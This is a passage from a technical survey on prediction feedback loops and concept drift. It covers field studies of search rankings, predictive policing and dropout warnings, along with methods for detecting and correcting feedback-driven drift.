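In every arrangement, the top result received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings are close to stable points. A search engine that ranked results by raw click counts would keep the current top result at the top, even if another would have attracted more clicks there. But quality also mattered. Google's own first result attracted more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there. A search engine that allowed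 for the effect of position could use such differences to improve its ranking.

Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem for retraining assumes that a small change in the predictor causes only a small change in the data. The feedback in a single search can be too strong to meet this condition. If two results score 0.801 and 0.800, a change of 0.002 in one score could swap them and reduce the top result's clicks by almost half, while a much larger change would have no effect if the scores were far apart. The assumption could still hold for a search engine as a whole, because a small update swaps the results of only a few of its millions of searches.

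The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone. The design also assumes that one altered page doesn't affect what a person does on the next. This is plausible for small changes, which test users didn't seem to notice, but it excludes slower effects, such as users losing trust in the top result. Larger changes are hard to test for long. The European Commission had to stop its own experiment on Bing after a week because the results had become noticeably worse. The 85 participants were also far too few to influence how Google trains its ranking, so their experiment measured how position affects clicks but not how those clicks affect later rankings.

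Recommendations can also change what people do beyond the next click. *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (2018) describes a Firefox extension that replaced the new tab page and recorded which sites users visited and how they got there. The researchers could switch between four versions of the page without the user's knowledge. They found that recommendations strongly reduced exploration. If a browser chooses its recommendations from past visits, less exploration would also leave it with fewer new sites to recommend, creating a feedback loop. The experiment is evidence only about how users respond, because the researchers controlled the page.

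### Patrol maps in Los Angeles

In the simulations of policing, patrols discovered crime but didn't prevent it, and the predictor sent more and more officers to the same district. Three field studies of patrol maps provide evidence on whether real patrols have the same effect on crime records.

Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department tested an algorithm that uses the same formula as PredPol. Every day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and instructions to patrol them when they had time. Each day was randomly assigned to use boxes chosen by either the algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers didn't know which. The forecasts used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles.

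Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on 249 days when police used an algorithm's maps of predicted crime with arrests on 261 days when they used an analyst's maps. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested didn't differ significantly between the two sets of days, either across police divisions or inside the areas marked on the maps. Total arrests in each division didn't differ significantly either.

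Inside the boxes, however, officers made about twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days. This appears to be because the algorithm had picked places with more crime, since arrests per crime were no higher.

| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes in the analyst's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes in the algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

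Only the difference in Foothill was statistically significant.

The trial compared the algorithm's maps with analysts' maps and had no comparison group of patrols without a map. If both kinds of map sent officers disproportionately to Black neighbourhoods, the comparison would not reveal it. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't determine whether the arrests were biased to begin with. They also had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest, which could have increased without changing the arrest figures.

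Some of those who ran the trial also had links to the company that sold the algorithm. Jabri (2023) writes in *Algorithmic Policing* that authors affiliated with PredPol wrote the 2015 paper on the trial's crime results. Brantingham and Mohler were two of its seven authors, but Jabri doesn't specify which authors were affiliated. Random assignment and hiding the maps' source from officers protect against some kinds of bias, but an independent replication would make the result more convincing.

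Because arrests doubled inside the boxes, a predictor trained on arrests would have received about twice as many records from its own boxes as from the analysts' boxes, and this feedback might have reinforced its choices. The Los Angeles predictor used reported crimes instead, so the extra arrests didn't enter its data. Brantingham and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to forecasts based on arrests or on offences that police have more discretion to pursue.

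### Dedicated patrols in Philadelphia

If patrols prevent crime, the places they visit should have fewer crimes recorded later. In Los Angeles, at average patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps. Only the first reduction was statistically significant, and the estimates were too imprecise to show that either kind of map worked better.

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, tested what officers should do with a forecast. They used a different program, HunchLab, and declared no financial ties to the companies that had owned it. They randomly divided 20 police districts between four conditions:

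- ordinary policing without forecasts
- officers learned of the predicted areas at the start of their shift
- a marked police car also patrolled those areas
- an unmarked car patrolled them instead

The trial covered property crime for three months in the summer of 2015 and violent crime for three months the following winter.

The most promising result was that districts patrolled by marked cars had 31% less property crime in and around the predicted boxes than districts with ordinary policing. But the 95% interval ran from 73% less to 78% more, so the trial can't establish whether the cars had any effect. Violent crime was higher in all three patrol conditions than in the districts with ordinary policing, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

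The main difficulty was the small number of crimes. During the 90 shifts of the summer phase, the five comparison districts together recorded 68 property crimes in the predicted areas. A prediction that covers a few streets for eight hours can be useful to a patrol officer, but the smaller the area and the shorter the shift, the longer researchers need to find out whether the patrol changed anything.

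### Crime and arrests inside patrol boxes

Jabri had much more data, from an American jurisdiction with over a million residents, and used a change in its PredPol system as a natural experiment. On 20 November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used to choose the boxes. PredPol kept calculating boxes by the old method but stopped sending them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers had received with boxes that the same method chose after the change. The comparison adjusted for recent crime, each location's usual crime level and the boxes chosen by the new method.

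The table gives the estimated effect of sending a box to officers, per 1,000 boxes per shift.

| Recorded incidents | Average in a PredPol box | Effect of sending the box to officers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | 9.35 | −2.91 |
| Calls about gunshots | 0.49 | +0.58 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.68 | +0.78 |

Serious crime fell by about 30%, though the 95% interval runs from almost no reduction to about 60%. It also fell when Jabri included the eight surrounding boxes, which suggests that crime hadn't simply moved next door. Jabri found a reduction with a second method too, which compared boxes just above and below the predictor's estimated cut-off. There was no record of where police cars went, so these are the effects of sending officers a box, whether or not they patrolled it. The evidence for an increase in traffic incidents is weaker than the evidence for the other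 two results.

The records therefore changed in opposite directions. Patrols probably deter burglary and robbery, so a forecast of these crimes is partly self-defeating. Gunshot reports rose, perhaps because officers heard shots themselves or because residents were more willing to call when police were nearby. Since PredPol used these calls to choose its boxes, that part of the forecast was self-fulfilling. Traffic incidents weren't among PredPol's inputs, but a force that used them could also create a feedback loop.

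As a rough guide, if PredPol gave every incident equal weight, the fall in serious crime would outweigh the rise in gunshot calls by 2.3 records per 1,000 boxes. Recorded risk would then fall where officers patrolled, and the predictor would tend to send them elsewhere. This is the opposite of runaway patrols, but it can also produce wrong predictions, because if patrols alone caused the fall, crime could return once officers left.

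Jabri also compared the change in each racial group's arrests with the number expected without patrols. Within the boxes and the surrounding area, arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell, but arrests of Black people didn't fall in proportion. For traffic incidents, Jabri found weak evidence that arrests of Black people rose, and the increase was disproportionate compared with arrests of white people.

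These results may be compatible with those of the Los Angeles trial. That trial compared two ways of choosing boxes, whereas Jabri compared sending officers to a box with not sending them. Both results would be right if extra patrols increase racial disparities no matter how the police choose the boxes.

### Why the trials couldn't detect runaway patrols

None of these studies observed runaway feedback between patrols and crime records, but none could have ruled it out. In Los Angeles, the same division switched between the algorithm's forecasts and the analysts' from day to day, so the crime history behind each new forecast included both kinds of day. If patrols had gradually distorted the records, the distortion would have affected the algorithm's maps and the baseline for both groups of days, and comparing the groups would have missed much of the effect.

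The trials were also short. The longest part of the Los Angeles trial lasted 239 days, and each phase in Philadelphia lasted about 90. In the urn example with 1.2 times as much crime in one district, the patrols overshoot the correct share only after the records have grown to 2.7 times their original number. That would take about 20 months for a force that started with a year of records and kept adding to them at the same rate.

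All three police forces also fixed the number of boxes per division or district, which prevented patrols from shifting from one district to another. The Los Angeles maps had 20 boxes per division, the Philadelphia maps had three per district, and Jabri's jurisdiction used 24 per district and shift. Patrols could still become concentrated on a few streets within a district. The Philadelphia software added a little randomness to its choices because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring. This randomness would also have weakened feedback within districts.

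In Jabri's data, the old method chose 1,924 boxes for the day shift at least once over about nine months. It chose almost half of them on fewer than six days, but about 120 on more than 100 days. These choices were less concentrated than the simulated patrols that ended up in a single district. However, the counts alone can't show whether the most often chosen boxes had persistently high crime or whether earlier patrols had helped to get them chosen again.

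The central assumption of the urn model also remains untested. It concerns crimes that officers discover, while the Los Angeles predictor used reported thefts and burglaries. Jabri's gunshot calls come closest to discovered crime in these studies, since some may have come from officers, but they are only one of several inputs. A direct test would give different districts separate predictors for several years, retrain each only on its own district's records, and include offences that police mainly find on patrol. It would also need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on where the police go, such as a survey of residents.

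### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

A predictor can also be accurate but change little. From 2012, Wisconsin's public schools used a Dropout Early Warning System that estimated each student's chance of graduating on time, so they could help students at high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using nearly a decade of data.

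In "Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools" (2023), Perdomo et al. evaluated a system used across Wisconsin to predict which students would drop out. They found that it ranked students accurately by risk. To estimate whether a high-risk label helped, they compared students just on either side of the cut-off, who were otherwise very similar. The label may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect. They also argue that schools could target help just as efficiently by using information about students' schools and districts instead of individual scores.

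A risk label can help keep a student in school only if teachers see it, have something useful to offer, and give that help to students who wouldn't otherwise have received it. The comparison measures the combined effect of these steps, so a small effect can't be used to tell which of them failed. The comparison also covers students near the cut-off, and its result may not apply to those at the highest risk.

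With such a weak response, feedback would hardly affect retraining. Suppose 60% of a group of students would graduate without a label and 63% would graduate with one. A predictor retrained on the new records would forecast 63%, understating the group's risk without help by three percentage points. The error would be much larger at the hypothetical school whose help always worked. The feedback in Wisconsin was probably weak because the predictions did little to help the students.

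### Comparison with theory and simulation

The studies observed different parts of the loop, and none compared successive predictors retrained on the behaviour that earlier ones had changed.

| Study | Effect on behaviour | Path back to the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, search results | Large and immediate change in clicks | Too few participants to affect the ranking |
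| Brantingham and colleagues, Los Angeles | No significant difference in arrests by ethnic group | Predictor used reported crimes, not arrests |
| Ratcliffe and colleagues, Philadelphia | Uncertain reduction in property crime | Not tested |
| Jabri, patrol boxes | Less serious crime, more gunshot calls | Some of these records were inputs, but the effect on later boxes is unknown |
| Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, Wisconsin | Small or no increase in graduation | Not tested |

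The search experiment supports an assumption behind the simulations of recommenders. Chaney and colleagues' simulated users valued an item in second place at 57% of its value in first place, and an item in third place at 42%. On Google, the first result got 56% as many clicks when it was moved to second place, and about 37% as many in third. The close match is partly a coincidence, because value and share of clicks are different measures, but it suggests that the simulated users didn't respond to position much more strongly than real people do.

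The field evidence on policing conflicts with the assumption that patrols do not affect crime. If patrols reduce burglary and robbery as much as Jabri estimates, simulations with fixed crime rates exaggerate the feedback for these crimes and may even get its direction wrong. Such simulations are more plausible for drug offences, which Lum and Isaac simulated in Oakland, because patrols may discover more of these offences than they prevent. None of these field studies tested a predictor trained on drug offences.

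## Detecting drift and finding its cause

Most of these field studies took months or years, but an organisation that relies on a predictor needs to know much sooner if the predictor has stopped working. The organisation can test for drift automatically as new data arrive. These tests often detect a change, but finding out whether the predictor caused it usually takes an experiment.

### Tests on inputs, errors and calibration

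The simplest tests compare recent inputs with the training data. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two samples in the share of records below any one value. If 20% of viewers in the training data were under 20 and 32% are this week, the statistic for age is at least 0.12. These tests don't require outcomes, so a lender can run them on the day people apply. But they can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as football fans losing interest at the end of the season.

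Error tests compare forecasts with outcomes. Calibration tests do this separately for people with similar forecasts. If a lender forecast a 5% risk of default for each of 1,000 borrowers, 50 should default, give or take 7. If 75 do, the forecasts were almost certainly too low.

Calibration tests can also reveal forecasts that are too high. Suppose a predictor gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% risk of default, but only 20 default. If the lender counts every risk below 50% as a forecast of repayment, it finds 20 errors instead of the expected 50. The error count would suggest that the predictor had improved, even though it overstated the risk by a factor of 2.5. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) argue that only a rise in errors should trigger an alarm, because developers don't need to act on an improvement. That is reasonable if developers only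 want to know when to retrain, but such an alarm would miss this overestimate, which may be leading the lender to charge its borrowers too much.

Error and calibration tests both require outcomes, which can take years to observe for a loan. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes substitutes. Developers can monitor the inputs, the distribution of the forecasts, or how well a second model imitates the first. In each case, they have to assume that a change in what they monitor is a sign of rising errors.

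### How an error-based detector works

Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, divide error-based detectors into three groups, which use control charts, windows of recent data, or ensembles of several models. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, belongs to the first group. It works as follows:

1. After each of n outcomes, DDM calculates the share of wrong forecasts so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/n).
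2. It stores the values of p and s from the point at which p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, it issues a warning and starts to save new cases.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, it reports drift. The developers then train a new predictor on the saved cases, and the count starts again.

Suppose a predictor got 100 of its first 1,000 cases wrong, so p_min is 10% and s_min is 0.95%. The alarm level is then 12.8%. If the error rate on new cases suddenly doubles to 20%, DDM will typically issue a warning about 105 cases after the change and report drift about 240 cases after it. With 10,000 earlier cases instead of 1,000, it would need about 640 cases to report the same change, because it averages the new errors over a longer history.

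Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN), another widely used detector, avoids this problem by keeping a window of recent results that can grow or shrink. It repeatedly splits the window in two and reports drift if the averages of the older and newer parts differ by more than chance would explain.

### Outliers and false alarms

In the first DDM example, 21 wrong forecasts in a row would trigger an alarm. A run that long would almost never occur by chance at an error rate of 10%, but it doesn't necessarily mean that behaviour has changed permanently. The errors could all come from one atypical person who uses the site heavily, or from a rare event such as a power cut.

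Developers could limit the effect of the atypical person by counting at most one error per user per day. That doesn't help with a rare event that affects everyone at once. The first day of a lockdown and a day-long power cut might produce the same errors, and developers who had only the predictor's records would have to wait to see whether behaviour returned to normal. If it didn't, they would have used a bad predictor while they waited.

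Running many tests also produces false alarms. If a company tests 200 independent inputs every day and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get two a day on average and at least one on 87% of days. Reducing the chance per test to 0.005% would lower the daily chance of any false alarm to about 1%, but the tests would then miss smaller changes.

With enough data, a test for drift detects differences too small to matter. If 50.0% of a million visitors used a phone last month and 50.2% of a million do this month, the difference is statistically significant but would hardly affect most predictors. The choice of periods can also create apparent drift. A site that compared each weekend with the weekdays before it would find a change every week.

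### Comparisons of detectors

In most real data, nobody knows exactly when behaviour changed, so researchers can't easily check whether a drift detector's alarm was right. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore inserted changes into seven real datasets. They shuffled the records to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each dataset and type of change. They tuned each of 14 detectors on six datasets and tested it on the seventh.

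The table gives average results for two of the four types of change, both introduced gradually. For the first, the researchers relabelled every case in one outcome category as belonging to another. For the second, they rearranged the input columns.

| Detector | Monitors | Relabelled outcomes: changes detected | Relabelled outcomes: correct alarms | Rearranged inputs: changes detected | Rearranged inputs: correct alarms |
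|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 59% | 23% | 87% | 33% |
| STEPD | Errors | 54% | 23% | 84% | 33% |
| DDM | Errors | 78% | 6% | 69% | 4% |
| ADWIN | Errors | 27% | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| GMA | Errors | 100% | 8% | 100% | 7% |
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 0% | 0% | 76% | 66% |

GMA detected every change, but more than nine in ten of its alarms were false. Even SEED and STEPD, which did best overall, produced mostly false alarms. ABCD(X) was the most reliable detector when inputs were rearranged, but it was useless when outcomes were relabelled, because relabelling doesn't change the inputs.

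These figures are only a rough guide to performance on human behaviour. Several datasets come from sensors or nature, such as gas measurements and forest cover. Shuffling also removed daily and seasonal patterns, which could cause further false alarms in practice. The detectors received every outcome immediately.

Iovine and colleagues compared ten detectors on 16 datasets and got a different result for DDM, which had relatively few false alarms but was slow. ADWIN detected the most changes and was among the fastest, but it was more prone to false alarms. The settings may explain part of the disagreement, since Iovine and colleagues used the defaults. They also counted repeated alarms about the same change separately from false alarms.

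How well a detector performs also depends on the predictor it monitors. On one dataset with gradual drift, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM had the best overall score of three detectors with one type of predictor and the worst with another. Cerqueira and colleagues report that detector rankings largely stayed the same across five types of predictor on one dataset. But in their results, the Page–Hinkley detector scored 0 out of 1 with two of the predictors and 0.78 with another, where it tied for second place. Developers should therefore test a detector with the predictor they use.

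### Why a self-fulfilling loop can pass these tests

In the coin example from the theory of retraining, the first forecast is that 70% of viewers will finish a clip, and feedback raises the share to 72%. A calibration test would need about 4,500 viewings to detect this gap with confidence. After one retraining, the gap is only 0.2 percentage points, and the test would need about 450,000 viewings. At the stable point, the forecast and the observed frequency are both 72.2%, so no amount of data from the site would reveal a gap.

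The other tests would not detect a problem either, because the average squared error falls slightly as the loop develops and the mix of clips stays the same. Developers would conclude that the predictor was working well, which is true of its forecasts, but they would not discover that 2.2 percentage points of the clip's completion rate came from their own display.

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, tested the drift detectors DDM and ADWIN in simulations where successful predictions made similar cases more common. DDM did not detect the self-fulfilling loop in any scenario, because the loop didn't increase the error rate and sometimes reduced it. ADWIN detected all but the weakest loops when the predictor was driving them. But ADWIN reacts the same way to outside change, so developers couldn't tell from its alarm that they had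 a feedback loop.

### Classifying drift by cause

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) classifies drift by which part of the process that generates the data has changed. It represents this process as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

| Type of drift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | How common the values of a starting variable are | More teenagers visit a video site during the holidays |
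| Endogenous | How one variable in the diagram affects another | The same income now leads people to take out more loans |
| Target | How the outcome depends on its direct causes | A football fan stops watching football clips |
| Confounder | A factor that affects both an input and the outcome | Patients are more seriously ill, so more of them get a treatment and fewer recover |
| Structural | Which variables affect which | A new tax begins to influence demand for a product |

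The literature on feedback uses "exogenous" for outside change and "endogenous" for change caused by the predictor. Barboza and colleagues don't use the terms this way, and they have no separate category for drift that a predictor causes. A recommender could cause different types of drift, for example by attracting more teenagers or by changing what football fans watch, so identifying the type wouldn't establish whether the recommender was responsible.

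The type of drift is also hard to identify from data. In simulations by Barboza and colleagues, exogenous drift changed the measured relation between inputs and outcomes even though every cause still had the same effect. An analyst could easily mistake this for concept drift. For example, if nobody recorded how ill patients were, the analyst couldn't tell from the records alone that a treatment still worked as well as before.

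The right response to drift depends on its cause. Barboza and colleagues suggest that discarding what a predictor has learned helps when new behaviour contradicts the old pattern, but not when people have moved into a range where the predictor has little training data. They hypothesise that this is why adding DDM to a continuously learning predictor helped in some simulations and seemed to reduce its accuracy in others.

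### Adding noise to predictions

A company could look for feedback by switching the predictor off for a while, but other software may depend on its output. In 2014 Wager, Chamandy and colleagues described an alternative in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*. They define feedback as the difference between the predictor's next prediction and the one it would have made if it had never published any. Today's and tomorrow's predictions are usually similar anyway, because people's habits persist, so a correlation between them is no evidence of feedback. The method therefore adds a small random change to each prediction:

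1. For each case, the system calculates a prediction, ŷ_t, and draws a random number, ν, from a distribution with an average of zero.
2. It publishes ŷ_t + ν and acts on that value.
3. In the next period, it calculates a new prediction, ŷ_(t+1), from the new inputs.
4. The researchers fit a straight line to predict ŷ_(t+1) from ν. Its slope is an estimate of the feedback strength, b.

If feedback is linear, and u is the next prediction without feedback, then

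ŷ_(t+1) = u + b · (ŷ_t + ν)

The noise is unrelated to people's tastes, the season or the news. It can affect the next prediction only if publishing the current one changed something. The slope is

b̂ = Cov(ŷ_(t+1), ν) / Var(ν)

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together, and Var is the variance. If adding 2 seconds to watch-time forecasts raises the next forecasts by 1 second on average, b is 0.5.

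With n independent cases, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

(standard deviation of the next predictions) / (standard deviation of the noise × √n)

If the predictions have a natural standard deviation of 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and there are 50,000 cases, the standard error is 1/(0.1 × √50,000), or about 0.045. The 95% interval then extends about 0.09 on either side of the estimate, which is precise enough to detect a feedback strength of 0.5 but not 0.05. To halve the standard error, the researchers would need to double the standard deviation of the noise or use four times as many cases.

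They can also improve precision by adjusting for today's predictions. If these account for three quarters of the variance in the next ones, the remaining standard deviation is 0.5 and the standard error falls to about 0.022.

Feedback may not be linear. For example, a search engine might feature a result only when its score passes a threshold, so feedback could jump at that point. Wager and colleagues therefore extend the method to fit a curve, f, that gives the effect of each published prediction. The method uses the noise to measure only differences in feedback between predictions, so it couldn't detect feedback that raised every later prediction by the same amount, whatever prediction was published.

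#### The pilot study

Wager and colleagues tested the method on a search-engine classifier that its developers were about to connect more closely to other predictive systems. They inserted artificial feedback into historical logs rather than detecting a natural feedback loop. They used about half a dozen rules, such as increasing a certain input by a random amount if it was already high and the published prediction was positive.

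The experiment used half of the dataset's roughly 100,000 records to fit the classifier and the other half to simulate five periods with added noise. The estimated curve closely resembled the inserted feedback, even though the rules violated the method's assumption that feedback depends only on the published prediction. The 2013 version of *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* reports further simulations in which the method also gave accurate results when there was no feedback. The tests show that the calculation works on realistic data, but they don't show how often real systems have feedback or how strong it is.

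The method measures feedback only from one prediction to the next. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) states the assumption that, once the latest prediction is known, earlier ones have no further effect. This may be false if a user's tastes change gradually over months of recommendations. Wager and colleagues also keep the predictor's parameters fixed. If developers retrained the predictor between the two predictions, some of the feedback would spread to all cases through the shared parameters, and comparing cases with different noise would not detect that part.

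Another difficulty is that noise in one prediction can affect other cases. On a ranked page, a video that moves up pushes another down. The noise also makes the published predictions slightly less accurate. A video site may accept this, but a lender that used the method would charge some identical applicants different interest rates at random.

### Alternating predictions in a checkerboard

Gower-Winter and colleagues propose a more forceful experiment, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection. It tests whether predictions change which kinds of cases turn up, as when approving certain applicants encourages similar people to apply. A lender could divide applicants into income bands, then predict repayment in alternate bands and default in the rest, regardless of what its usual predictor would forecast. After 1,000 applications, it would swap the predictions and repeat the experiment.

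For each trial period, the method compares the mix of cases in the first 100 with that in the last 100. A statistical test checks whether the change in mix differs between correct and incorrect predictions. Each band receives both kinds of prediction in turn, so a lasting difference between rich and poor applicants shouldn't be mistaken for feedback.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on generated data in which each prediction of a certain kind made similar cases slightly more likely. It detected strong feedback reliably, and longer trial periods helped it detect weak feedback. When there was no feedback, it reported some in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. The upper end is much higher than it should be, because they had set the test's threshold at 1%, though they consider these rates low.

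Sudden outside changes caused few problems unless they happened more often than the predictions switched. Gradual change can make the method give wrong results if a cluster of cases happens to move from one band to another during a trial.

They also inserted feedback into three real datasets. In the data on water quality and loan applications, the method detected nearly all the feedback except the weakest. It failed on credit-card transactions, of which only 0.172% belonged to the rarer class. This would be a serious limitation for models that predict fraud or other rare events.

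The checkerboard method works best before a feedback loop has settled. It detected feedback less often when the researchers sent some cases to a predictor that drove the mix of cases towards a stable state. They haven't tested it in a live system, where it would give some people deliberately wrong predictions. This might be acceptable for a short time on a video site, but not in a hospital.

### Comparing three successive predictors

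Hardt shows how to estimate b without adding noise by comparing three successive predictors from ordinary retraining. If the feedback is linear and nothing else changes, each change in the forecast is b times the previous change.

Suppose a video would get 3 seconds of watch time without feedback, b is 0.5, and the site first forecasts 4 seconds. Retraining gives forecasts of 5 and then 5.5 seconds. The changes are 1 and 0.5, so their ratio gives the correct value of b. For many videos at once, Hardt's estimate is

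b̂ = (1 + δ) · ⟨f_(t+2) − f_(t+1), f_(t+1) − f_t⟩ / ‖f_(t+1) − f_t‖²

The angle brackets denote the average product of the two changes over all videos, the denominator is the average squared first change, and δ is the penalty on large forecasts. The estimate works only while the forecasts are still changing. At a stable point both changes are zero, and near it, random errors from limited data could easily be larger than the changes.

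Outside change can make the estimate meaningless. If news raised viewers' interest in the video from 5 to 5.5 seconds, the forecasts could be 4, 5 and 5.5 seconds without any feedback, and the formula would still give b = 0.5. Hardt acknowledges that when the stable signal or the feedback strength varies over time, successive predictors no longer identify b without further assumptions. Lee and Zrnic think outside and self-caused change usually occur together, so this is a serious obstacle in practice.

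### Randomly held-out groups

A company can separate the change its predictor causes from outside change by keeping a random group of people away from the predictor's influence. For example, a video site could give 1% of its users a feed in random order. News and seasons affect both groups, so the change in the held-out group measures outside change, and the difference between the groups measures the predictor's effect. If average daily viewing rises from 30 to 33 minutes in the held-out group and from 30 to 36 in the main group, outside change accounts for three minutes of the main group's increase and the predictor for the other three.

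This comparison can reveal feedback even at a stable point, where the predictor's own data seem to confirm its predictions. It also detects an effect that is the same for everyone, which the noise method misses. But earlier recommendations may have influenced existing users' tastes and habits, and this influence could take months to fade, so a held-out group of new users gives a clearer comparison.

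As in other controlled experiments, people in one group can influence those in the other, and this spillover makes the measurement less reliable. On a video site, creators may start making whatever the predictor promotes, which changes the videos available to both groups. Suppose the predictor adds six minutes of viewing in the main group and, through spillover, two in the held-out group. An analyst comparing the groups would estimate its effect at four minutes and wrongly attribute the other two to outside change.

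Spillover can also work in the opposite direction. If a navigation service sends most drivers away from a busy road, held-out drivers who stay on it will get home faster. Comparing the groups would then understate the time the service saved, and might even suggest that it made journeys slower.

Researchers can reduce spillover by holding out whole towns, schools or groups of friends, since people influence one another mostly within such groups. But this leaves far fewer independent units to compare. The policing trial in Philadelphia, for example, had only 20 districts.

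## Limiting drift

Retraining is the usual response to drift, but it can't repair a feedback loop if the new records contain the same distortion as the old ones. Developers may also have to change which records they collect, how much each one counts, or what the predictor does when it is uncertain.

### Weighting selectively recorded data

Police discover more of the crime in districts they patrol more. If they know the chance π that a patrol went to each district, they can correct for this by giving each record from that district a weight of 1/π. The method is called inverse probability weighting, and the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson described it for surveys in 1952.

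Suppose every 100 patrols discover an average of 12 crimes in district A and 10 in district B, so crime is again 1.2 times as common in A. The force sends 800 of its 1,000 patrols to A.

| District | Patrols | Crimes discovered | Weight | Weighted crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 96 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 120 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 100 |

The raw records put 83% of the crime in A, while the weighted ones give the correct share, 54.5%. On average, the weighted share is the same however patrols are divided, as long as both districts get some, so this month's patrols no longer distort next month's.

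Ensign and colleagues get the same result by discarding records. In their urn model, an officer who discovers a crime draws a second ball and adds a new ball only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. If p is A's share of the balls, the chance of adding a ball is p · λ_A · (1 − p) for A and (1 − p) · λ_B · p for B. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates. In the example above, the force would keep 20% of its records from A and 80% of those from B, or about 19 and 16 crimes.

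A police force can do this with a commercial predictor whose workings are secret, because the method only requires filtering the input. Ensign and colleagues found that PredPol's corrected forecasts for Oakland were still noisy. Discarding data adds to the noise, and in the example it removes about 81 of 116 records, whereas weighting keeps them all.

The correction should apply only to crimes that officers discover. If residents report 60 crimes in A and 50 in B, those numbers are already in the right ratio. Dividing them by the patrol shares would give 75 and 250, and B would seem to have over three times as much crime as A. The method also assumes that a patrol is equally good at discovering crime in both districts. If officers overlook offences in B that they would record in A, the weighted counts will still understate crime in B relative to A.

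Weights become unreliable when the chance of recording a case is small. If B gets only 10 of the 1,000 patrols, each crime found there counts as 100. The estimate for B is still right on average, but there is a 35% chance that the patrols find nothing and B seems free of crime. Developers often cap the weights to reduce this noise, which brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 20, a single crime found in B would count as 20 instead of 100, and A would seem to have six times as much crime as B.

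If B gets no patrols, the weight is 1/0 and there are no records to weight. A lender that rejects every applicant with a credit score below 600 has the same problem. All its borrowers scored at least 600, so however it weights them, using them to predict how lower-scoring applicants would repay is extrapolation.

#### A correction for recommenders

Krauth and colleagues adapted inverse weighting to recommenders that retrain repeatedly. Their method weights each rating by the inverse of the chance that the recommender would suggest that item to that user, given its estimates at the time. The recommender can calculate this chance exactly because its own selection rule sets it. But it has to select items partly at random, since a recommender that always suggests its top five items gives every other item a chance of zero.

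Many recommenders also never suggest the same item to a user twice, so once an item has been recommended, its chance of being recommended again is zero. Krauth and colleagues fill this gap with the user's earlier rating. They assume that tastes stay the same, that recommending one item doesn't affect the ratings of others in the same round, and that every item has had some chance of being recommended to every user. The first assumption fails if recommendations change what people like.

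They tested the correction in a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items. It reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings by about 9%, from 2.001 to 1.818, while the best earlier correction reached 1.896. The test was favourable to weighting, because each of a user's top 100 items was only ten times as likely to appear as each of the others. On a real site that ratio could be far larger, which could make the weighted estimates much noisier.

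The correction made users' recommendations less alike in the simulated world where feedback had increased homogenisation, but more alike in the one where feedback had reduced it.

### Exploration

Exploration means making some decisions at random to collect data that the predictor didn't select. If the police assign 5% of 1,000 monthly patrols to A or B at random, B gets about 25 patrols even when the predictor sends the other 950 to A. Every crime then has some chance of entering the records, and no inverse-probability weight is above 40 because each district has at least a 2.5% chance of getting any given patrol.

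Learning from so few patrols is slow. If the true rate is 10 crimes per 100 patrols, the standard error of B's estimated rate after n patrols is 3/√n times the true rate. At 25 patrols a month, that is 60% of the true rate after one month. Reducing it to 10% takes 900 patrols, or three years, and by then the crime rate may have changed.

Jiang and colleagues studied how much exploration would stop a recommender from pushing a user's interests to extremes. Unlike selective recording, this process changes the user, so reweighting the records cannot undo it. In their model, even purely random recommendations eventually make interests extreme if the set of items is fixed. Random choice only slows the process, because each item still appears repeatedly.

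The recommender therefore needs a continual supply of new items, and the total needed grows in proportion to the number of steps. If it displays five items at each step and no item may appear more than ten times, 5,000 steps require at least 2,500 items. Jiang and colleagues simulated 10,000 steps, starting from 100 items and adding more at different rates.

| Recommender | Growth to about 600 items | Growth to about 50,000 items |
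|---|---|---|
| Random | Drift stops | Drift stops |
| Tries every new item first (UCB) | Drift almost stops | Drift stops |
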